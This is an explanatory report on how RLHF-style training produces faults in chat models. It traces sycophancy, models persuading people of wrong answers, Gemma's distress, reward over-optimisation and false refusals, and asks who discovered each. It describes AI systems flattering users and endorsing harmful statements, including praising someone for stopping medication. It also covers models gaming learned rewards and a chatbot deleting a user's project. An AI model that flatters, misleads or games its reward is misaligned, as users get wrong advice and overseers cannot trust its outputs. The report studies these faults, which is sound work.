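Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is harder to discover than a lost rhyme or a pointless refusal because raters may prefer sycophantic responses, so satisfaction can rise as the fault gets worse. Safety-motivated researchers measured sycophancy in chat models before Meta and Zhipu published accounts of their training, and neither account discusses it. Yet ordinary users exposed the best-known case, in April 2025, at a company that employed safety researchers.

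### How a 55% preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can agree with it or correct it. Raters prefer the agreeable wrong answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read or because they share the mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learns this preference will score the agreeable answer higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

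Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the reference model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, the results are:

| Policy | Agrees with the mistake | Corrects it | Raters prefer it to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 80% | – |
| Best policy with $\beta = 1$ | 23% | 77% | 50.2% |
| Best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ | 65% | 35% | 52.3% |
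| Best policy with $\beta = 0.05$ | 93% | 7% | 53.7% |

In the last row, the model has almost stopped correcting people, and its ratings have gone up. Real training would not have quite so strong an effect.

Rejection sampling can have the same effect, even though it has no $\beta$. If a model writes ten responses that are otherwise equally good, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing with the mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Rejection sampling will then select a response that agrees, because a reward 0.2 higher is enough to rank it first.

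More comparisons from the same raters would not help. They would only measure the 55% more precisely.

Most of the usual ways of noticing a fault also work badly here, which leaves testing for a fault that somebody has predicted. Benchmark scores may not change, since benchmark questions rarely include a user's mistaken opinion. Staff who read the outputs will see polite, fluent answers and miss the error unless they know the subject. The user who got the agreeable answer has no reason to complain.

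### The prediction and the first measurements

People worried about future AI predicted sycophancy. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that training on human approval could produce models that seek approval in ways people do not want. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for this in models trained only to be helpful. They used multiple-choice questions in which users first introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy, and the models tended to choose the answer that matched that view.

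Those questions were artificial, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether the fault also appeared in ordinary use (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). All of them were at Anthropic for at least part of the work, and Open Philanthropy paid for some of the computing. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat in four ways.

| What the user did | What the assistants did |
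|---|---|
| Asked for comments on an argument, poem or solution, and claimed to like or dislike it | Gave more positive comments if the user liked it and more negative ones if not |
| Replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggested a wrong answer while claiming to be very unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% in the case of Llama 2-Chat |
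| Asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet | Often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the poet when asked directly |

GPT-4 resisted wrong suggestions best, but all five assistants showed the fault.

The team then looked for the cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better. A statistical model then predicted from these labels which response people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

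A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable one higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

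The test was severe in that the agreeable replies were the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, which made the test milder, because a user who does is probably easier to please.

The evidence that preference training causes sycophancy was mixed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model did not cause the whole problem. Reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy, and two of the measured forms increased during it. However, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms.

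Other researchers soon found the same behaviour in open models. *When Large Language Models contradict humans* (2023) tested three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, two Mistral models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To varying degrees, the models agreed with users' opinions on politics and philosophy, even when users held opposite views, and copied users' mistakes. But on questions with an objective answer, they tended to keep confidently to their own choices despite misleading hints.

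### What Meta and Zhipu were looking for

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, more than six months after Perez and colleagues published their results. In the accompanying paper, Touvron and colleagues warned users about outdated knowledge, invented facts, weak performance outside English and excessive caution, but they did not mention sycophancy in their account of fine-tuning, safety and limitations.

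Meta did measure truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.2% for the largest base model to 64.1% for its chat version. The questions included no opinion from the user. A few months later, Sharma and colleagues took some of the same questions, added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and found the sycophancy that Meta's test had missed.

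Meta did train the model to contradict users in one situation. For prompts that annotators had classed as misinformation, Meta's template for a safe response began by refuting any false claim in the prompt. This safety measure was aimed at people trying to misuse the model, and it would not necessarily help someone honestly mistaken about a date or a diagnosis.

Hou and colleagues at Zhipu did not mention sycophancy either, although their ChatGLM report appeared in April 2024, six months after the Anthropic study. They warned that biased and deceptive preferences are often inevitable in human annotations, and observed that people's preferences lean towards style and formatting more than deep critical thinking. The only such bias they described correcting was length. Anyone can measure length by counting tokens, but measuring sycophancy requires knowing what the user believes and whether it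 is true.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, from July 2024, describes preference data about a model's manner. Annotators wrote instructions about tone, format or character, such as a request for a cheerful meal planner for a busy family, then talked to the model to see whether it kept following them. This data rewards a model for being cheerful when told to be, but does not test whether the cheerful planner would tell the family that its plan is bad.

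Later documents from China and the United States address flattery, which had already been in the news. In July 2025, Moonshot AI's written criteria for Kimi K2 marked down responses that opened by praising the user, and Meta's 2026 evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers sycophancy by name.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Users posted screenshots, including one in which ChatGPT told a person who had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The rollback took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

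The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) highlighted, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, published a week after the update, says that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

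A simple case shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

$$r = r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

and suppose the main reward scores an honest response 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1 point higher. The honest response wins as long as the weight $w$ is below 0.3. At 0.4 the flattering response wins, and training starts to push the whole model towards it. OpenAI published no weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.

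OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before the launch. The newsletter Interconnects lists the checks the company used:

- Standard tests of ability and behaviour, which generally looked good.
- Safety tests in high-risk areas. Flattery was not one of those areas.
- Trials in which a small number of users received the new model. They seemed to like it.
- Hands-on sessions in which experts talked to the model, known in the company as "vibe checks".

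The last check nearly caught the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". Their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the user trials had gone well.

The user trials could not have shown whether the model was too flattering, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery in training data, they will probably also press it in a trial. OpenAI needed a judgement from people who weren't the ones being flattered, and it got one after the launch, when users saw each other's screenshots.

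OpenAI was founded with safety in mind and had employed alignment researchers for years. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update. But nobody had turned the idea into a test that could stop a launch, so knowing about the risk was not enough to prevent it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised training and system prompts that steer the model away from sycophancy, more evaluations, and more chances for users to test models before release. The summary *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report* adds that problems like deception and unreliability could now block a launch even if the measured results were good. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

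Users found this fault within a few days, without any theory of AI risk. The change was sudden, so they could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. It was also extreme, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so somebody was bound to get a response absurd enough to share. If the model had grown slightly more agreeable with every update, it might never have caused a scandal.

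Users' usual complaints support this. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments, written between ChatGPT's release and June 2025, about seven chatbots, including DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. They used a language model to sort the complaints into seven types of risk from a US government framework. Users complained most often that a chatbot was wrong or unreliable. The framework has no category for flattery, so the study cannot show how often people noticed it, but users are unlikely to complain about a wrong answer that pleases them.

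### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Three weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta had a similar problem with popularity votes on the website LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers quote the resulting ranking in their advertising.

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, and readers could see that it wrote long, chatty responses full of emojis. Meta's Llama 3 team had removed excess emojis from its training data a year earlier.

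LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model for human preference. The downloadable version later entered the ranking in about 32nd place.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Choosing the best of them by popular vote is a form of rejection sampling, applied to whole models instead of responses.

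Meta tuned the experimental Maverick for votes and then released a different model, which suggests that it knew popularity and quality were not the same. Outsiders discovered that the two models differed because they could compare the published weights with the ranked model. Nobody showed that the experimental version was especially sycophantic.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, suggests what else those votes reward. It used a language model to judge how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. The datasets were the votes, Anthropic's comparisons and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared responses.

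| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Share won by the more agreeable response, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not a fault. The datasets differed most when users were wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

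Real users voting on their own conversations were therefore easier to flatter than paid annotators, at least on this subject. OpenAI's experience suggests the same, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured agreement, while the older reward limited it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This describes the data fairly, but they did not train a model on it. They noted that a dataset in which most users are correct could teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded. Something similar happened with length bias, where a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the reward model.

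### Newer measurements, and where they are thin

Now that models do much of the judging, sycophancy can come from sources other than preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they thought likely to encourage agreement, and had Claude Opus write marking criteria for them. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

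They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps against each set of criteria, and against an opposite set that played the value down. All 20 models trained on the attractive value agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.9%. The effect is small, and for 20 values picked at random it went in both directions. Still, it grew throughout training, and any developer that replaces raters with a model and a list of virtues could cause it by accident.

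The largest effect appeared after training. The team tested 14 models, including Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 3,298 messages in which invented users made doubtful claims. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so developers can evidently remove most of this fault through training.

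None of the 14 models was Chinese. Other researchers have filled some of the gap:

- Ivo Petrov and colleagues, in *BrokenMath* (2025), asked models to prove theorems that the researchers had quietly made false. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a "proof" about 70% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-5, the best model tested.
- Myra Cheng and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, tested 11 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done about half as often again as people did. In experiments, people also rated the flattering responses as better and trusted them more.
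- *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) compared small open models before and after fine-tuning.

The last of these offers the most direct evidence about training. Averaged over six prompt layouts, the sycophancy rate was 46% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 81% for Meta's fine-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 it was 62% before fine-tuning and 86% after. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 71% and 77% on two of the layouts, while the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored about 90% on both.

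Those rates depend heavily on the layout, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the fault. But fine-tuning made it worse in all 12 comparisons. Meta's fine-tuning included SFT as well as preference training, so the effects of the two can't be separated here. The researchers also reduced the fault without retraining by adjusting the model's internal activations, which cut the fine-tuned Llama 3.1's rate from 83% to 25% on one layout.

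Anyone with the weights, including Meta, could have run this comparison when Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. By October 2026, Meta had a team working on the subject. One of its members, Claudia Shi, had earlier co-written a well-known survey of RLHF's flaws with alignment researchers.

### Wrong answers that persuade

A rater who wants the truth can still reward a wrong answer if it is convincing enough. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common. The team, led by Jiaxin Wen of Tsinghua University, included researchers from Anthropic and several American universities.

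"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tested models trained with an ordinary RLHF pipeline. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

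The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked on models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not generalize to these models, which nobody had asked to mislead.

The time limit matters because somebody with an hour and a debugger would catch more of the faulty programs. But annotators also have limited time, and they would need more of it for harder questions. The results come from two tasks and one team's training setup, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial models.

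ChatGLM's results may show the same problem. Two Zhipu annotators compared responses from the 32-billion-parameter model before and after PPO, on 50 questions for each subject. On knowledge questions, they preferred the PPO version 36% of the time and the earlier one 14%. Yet the model's AlignBench score for professional knowledge, graded against reference answers, fell slightly after PPO, from 7.47 to 7.27.

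The two tests used different questions, and a fall of 0.2 may be due to chance. But a model that had become more convincing without becoming more accurate would produce results like these. In mathematics, where annotators can check the answer, PPO won only 16% of comparisons, the older version won 14%, and the rest were ties.

Programming improved more, with 22% for PPO against 6%. Hou and colleagues were cautious about this result, saying that their reward model still had difficulty finding errors in code and that most of the questions asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software. They treated this weakness as a limit on accuracy, and Wen's team later tested for it. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua worked on both the commercial lab's ChatGLM report and the safety study by Wen's team.

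### Distress in Gemma

Preference training can also leave faults that raters never see. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) describes one that appears only after a model has failed several times in a row. Users had posted examples of Google's Gemini chatbot berating itself, in one case before deleting a whole project.

The researchers gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Claude scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma, averaged 1.5 on the first turn and 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, a level at which it wrote things like "Why is my brain struggling?" For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

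To find the source, they compared base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Ai2's OLMo. A base model does not reliably answer in chat format, so they started each response with a reworded opening from one of Gemma's frustrated answers and let all six models continue. The three base models behaved similarly. From a neutral opening, the fine-tuned Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the fine-tuned Qwen or OLMo.

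Google's fine-tuning had therefore made the fault worse, while a Chinese company's and a non-profit's had reduced it. The study does not identify which step was responsible. Raters may have liked apologetic responses, which would make the fault related to sycophancy, or the habit may have come from SFT examples. Either way, a rater who sees only one or two turns would miss behaviour that builds up over eight turns.

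To repair this, Soligo and colleagues needed only one pass of DPO over 280 pairs, each matching a frustrated response with a calm one to the same puzzle. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, including on subjects other than puzzles, and the model's mathematics and reasoning did not suffer. They warned that training a more capable model not to express distress might hide the cause without removing it.

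The researchers were at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Imperial College London. They were concerned about reliability, as any company would be, but also that future models might abandon tasks or pursue other goals to escape distress, and that the distress might matter morally. Users had seen the symptom first, but tracing it to fine-tuning took researchers with those concerns and weights that Google, Alibaba and Ai2 had made public.

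## How much of the knowledge was borrowed

Meta, Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers when they described the faults of RLHF. Meta also trained on comparison data from both companies, and the Shanghai laboratory drew on alignment research when it introduced the problem of reward hacking. Zhipu, however, noticed forgetting in its own product and thought that others had neglected it. There seems to have been no safety-motivated report to borrow from for one fault, the falling probability of chosen responses under DPO.

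### Anthropic's and OpenAI's data in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained their first reward models on public data while they were still collecting their own comparisons. Their first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons, while Anthropic's two public datasets had 166,353, about 30 times as many. By the end, Meta's annotators had supplied just under half of all the comparisons.

| Source of comparisons | Number | Share |
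|---|---|---|
| Meta's annotators | 1,418,091 | 48.5% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 1,038,480 | 35.6% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 6.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 4.2% |
| Stanford, Reddit votes | 74,882 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 1.5% |
| Machine-made pairs | 33,139 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, web answers (WebGPT) | 13,333 | 0.5% |

(The rows add up to 2,920,903, slightly more than the total Meta printed.)

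Anthropic and OpenAI together supplied 12% of the comparisons, or 24% of those from outside Meta. Stack Exchange supplied far more, but Hugging Face's rule for turning the site's upvotes into scores came from a 2021 Anthropic paper led by Amanda Askell.

These shares understate Anthropic's part in Meta's safety work. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and all of its own safety data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all its own helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety data and the public sets.

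Meta could probably have done without the public data in the end. It kept them because it thought they might help the reward models generalise and resist reward hacking. The data certainly saved time, but they may not have changed the result, since Meta published no comparison of reward models trained with and without them.

Meta also checked for reward hacking with a second reward model trained only on public preference data. Without that data, Meta would have had to pay for an independent set of comparisons or do without the check.

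University researchers depended more heavily on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Singhal and colleagues studied length bias using three datasets. OpenAI had collected one of them, and another started from the instructions in Anthropic's data. Shen and colleagues at Fudan trained their reward models directly on Anthropic's comparisons. Zhipu, by contrast, relied on its own annotators.

### Borrowed code

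Ziegler and colleagues released their training code in 2019. The public version worked only with a small GPT-2 model and with comparisons collected in advance, but Hugging Face credits their paper and code for the structure of the PPO implementation in its training library, TRL. Hugging Face used TRL for StackLLaMA and Zephyr, and Singhal and colleagues used it to study length bias. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, another open library, reproduced InstructGPT's three training stages in April 2023.

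Hou and colleagues found the public libraries too inefficient for training all the weights of a large model, so Zhipu built its own system. Because that system still implemented the method OpenAI had described, a lab writing its own code is weak evidence that it developed its own ideas.

### Where the developers gave credit

Touvron and colleagues at Meta openly credited earlier work. They took their reward model's basic loss from Ouyang and colleagues and their reinforcement learning scheme from Stiennon and colleagues, and cited both when they reported that the KL penalty was useful. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic, a safety-motivated lab, had found that the two goals sometimes conflict. They also credited Anthropic with context distillation.

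Meta's team instead cited general machine learning research when discussing forgetting and reward models that become unreliable as the policy changes. Some of that research was by one of Llama 2's lead authors.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory cited two pieces of alignment research when it introduced the topic of reward hacking. One was a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that sorted the ways a measure can fail as a target into four types. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The other was a 2022 OpenAI study of over-optimisation.

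The Shanghai team also followed Anthropic in collecting new human comparisons of its latest policies. It adapted its loss for hard pairs from research on recognising objects in images. It cited nobody for its quick patches against single exploits, and may have come up with them itself. Alignment researchers had described the fault, but the team worked out part of the repair on its own.

Hou and colleagues at Zhipu cited Anthropic for the warning that human annotations can contain deceptive preferences. On length bias, they cited Singhal's and Shen's teams, who had themselves used data from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of the borrowing was indirect.

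Forgetting is harder to classify. Hou's team wrote that the problem "gets little attention in previous studies". But the InstructGPT paper, which they cited several times, had already reported that benchmark scores fell after RLHF and described a way to limit the drop. Perhaps they overlooked that passage, or saw little connection between lower reading scores and a chatbot that could no longer give its own name. Their remedy was similar to OpenAI's. Zhipu almost certainly found the symptoms, such as broken JSON, without help, because they appeared in its own model, ChatGLM.

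### Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation

The OpenAI study that the Shanghai laboratory cited, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how far a developer can optimize a policy against a reward model before the policy's responses get worse, partly because they thought a theory of such failures could be critical for "avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems".

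Measuring this with human raters would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model stand in for people:

1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
2. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of responses.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those judgements.
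4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score generally kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score for picking the best of $n$ responses followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and the gold score for reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

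Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For picking the best of $n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve is easy to calculate. The table uses invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
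| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A developer who went from 1,000 responses to 60,000 would pay 60 times as much for a worse result, and the proxy's score would not show the decline. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it still fit.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warned that this last result might depend on their settings.

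They also calculated the expected gain from retraining the reward model during training. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Five stages would add about $1.6\,\beta d$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages, which the team did not test. Nine months later, Touvron and colleagues suggested, without citing anyone, that regular updates might explain why they had seen no reward hacking.

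Because the gold model is right by definition, the experiment doesn't cover errors that arise when raters choose something they don't really want. Gao and colleagues gave an example from OpenAI's 2017 work, in which a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Sycophancy is the same kind of error, so even a perfect copy of the raters' preferences would not prevent it.

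Later researchers have built on the OpenAI study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the study's reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and might have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the OpenAI study as its closest experimental predecessor, but notes that the earlier study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

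### Who reported each fault first

The idea of over-optimisation came partly from outside alignment research. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In May 2017, Romain Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a summariser to maximise ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a human-written summary. The model with the highest ROUGE score produced the least readable summaries.

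A month later, Christiano and colleagues reported agents exploiting a reward learned from human preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues measured the fault in 2020, they cited the Salesforce work and repeated its test. Summary quality peaked sooner and much lower when they optimised ROUGE than with their reward model. Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford observed over-optimisation in small open models in May 2023, citing OpenAI's work.

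Stiennon and colleagues also measured length bias early on. They had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length also explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over one trained by imitation. Several teams mentioned longer outputs over the next three years, but Singhal and colleagues were the first to study length bias in detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) extended this work to other superficial features and found that such features predicted reward models' choices far better than people's.

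The earliest sign of the lost-variety problem is a precaution against it. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that the KL penalty also encourages varied output, and the 2020 summarisation team used it partly for that reason. In November 2022, a pseudonymous alignment researcher called janus described an OpenAI model that kept giving nearly the same answers and blamed RLHF, but it later turned out that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

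Knowledge of sycophancy is the easiest to trace to earlier work. Ajeya Cotra predicted the problem before Ethan Perez and colleagues measured it in Anthropic-led work in December 2022. In August 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested their own models with some of Perez's questions. Google also employed alignment researchers, so it is at best a borderline case of a developer without an alignment motive. The Chinese reports came much later, when Moonshot AI included a rule against opening with praise in 2025.

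| Fault | Earliest account found | Its authors' motive | First account without a clear alignment motive | Does it cite the earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation of a learned reward | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Alignment | Dubois and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes, OpenAI's later studies |
| Length bias | Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Alignment | Singhal and colleagues, October 2023, for a detailed study | Yes |
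| Lost variety | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019, as a precaution | Alignment and capability | Touvron and colleagues, July 2023 | No. They thought their finding was new |
| Forgetting | Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Mixed | Touvron and colleagues, July 2023 | Not for this fault |
| False refusals | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Alignment and product safety | Touvron and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes, for the conflict between helpfulness and safety |
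| Falling likelihood under DPO | Pal and colleagues, February 2024 | Commercial | The same | There was none to cite |
| Sycophancy | Perez and colleagues, December 2022 | Alignment | Wei and colleagues, August 2023 | Yes, and it reuses the questions |

Researchers with an alignment motive were the first to find six of the seven faults. They had an advantage, because they did most of the work on RLHF for language models until ChatGPT appeared, and the first people to use a method usually find its faults first. The seventh fault was in DPO, which was new to everyone. A company selling AI tools found that one first, but one fault is a small sample.

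### The limits of citation tracing

A citation does not prove that a team needed the earlier work. Meta cited Anthropic on the conflict between helpfulness and safety, but its staff noticed false refusals by chatting with the model. They would probably have noticed it lecturing people about dessert even if they had never read Anthropic's paper. A citation matters more for over-optimisation, because the symptom is a rising score, which looks like success.

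A missing citation also proves little about whether an idea was borrowed. Meta gathered new comparisons every week, as Anthropic had done, but cited Anthropic's description of that work only for other points. It credited its own earlier research for the need to keep the reward model up to date. Both Anthropic's work and Meta's own research could have influenced the practice, and the researchers might not remember which came first.

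Authors also cite carelessly. Meta's team cited a 2022 Anthropic paper for context distillation when describing Ghost Attention, but cited the 2021 paper that introduced the technique when describing safety training. A reader who followed only the first citation would date the technique a year too late.

Motives are just as hard to sort. Stiennon and colleagues were worried about future systems, but in the same passage they also complained about a fault in a current product, YouTube's recommending click-bait. They also hoped their results would lead other machine learning researchers to think harder about what they train models to do. The table groups all of these motives under "alignment".

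The table relies on publication dates, which favours organisations that publish. A company that had fixed a long-winded chatbot in 2021 without publishing the fix would not appear in it. OpenAI and Anthropic described their methods at length in 2022, when doing so did them little commercial harm, and Meta did the same in 2023.

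## Whether commercial demand would have been enough

Alignment researchers reported most of the faults first, but others might have found them a little later. Nobody can test this, so the dispute is about what companies would probably have done in the years before ChatGPT without alignment researchers. One of the method's inventors made the best-known argument about this.

### Christiano's case that RLHF was coming anyway

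Eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, Christiano responded to colleagues who thought his work on RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, since imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. He said it would matter more with time, but by then it would be "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it, meaning that several causes would each be enough to make that happen.

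Christiano argued that working on RLHF was useful even if others would have developed it anyway, because having it sooner let researchers start sooner on what comes next. He had in mind methods such as debate, which need much of the same machinery and in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper difficulties. He also wanted to steer companies towards a clean method with an adjustable reward and away from a collection of hacks.

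Being early has the same effect on products. Christiano accepted this but disputed its size. In a footnote he guessed, "wildly", that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

### Habryka's reply and the Bing chatbot

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had posted, disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable. He said that GPT-3 had been out for a year and a half and no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. It had actually been out for closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He mentioned Anthropic but didn't count it, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

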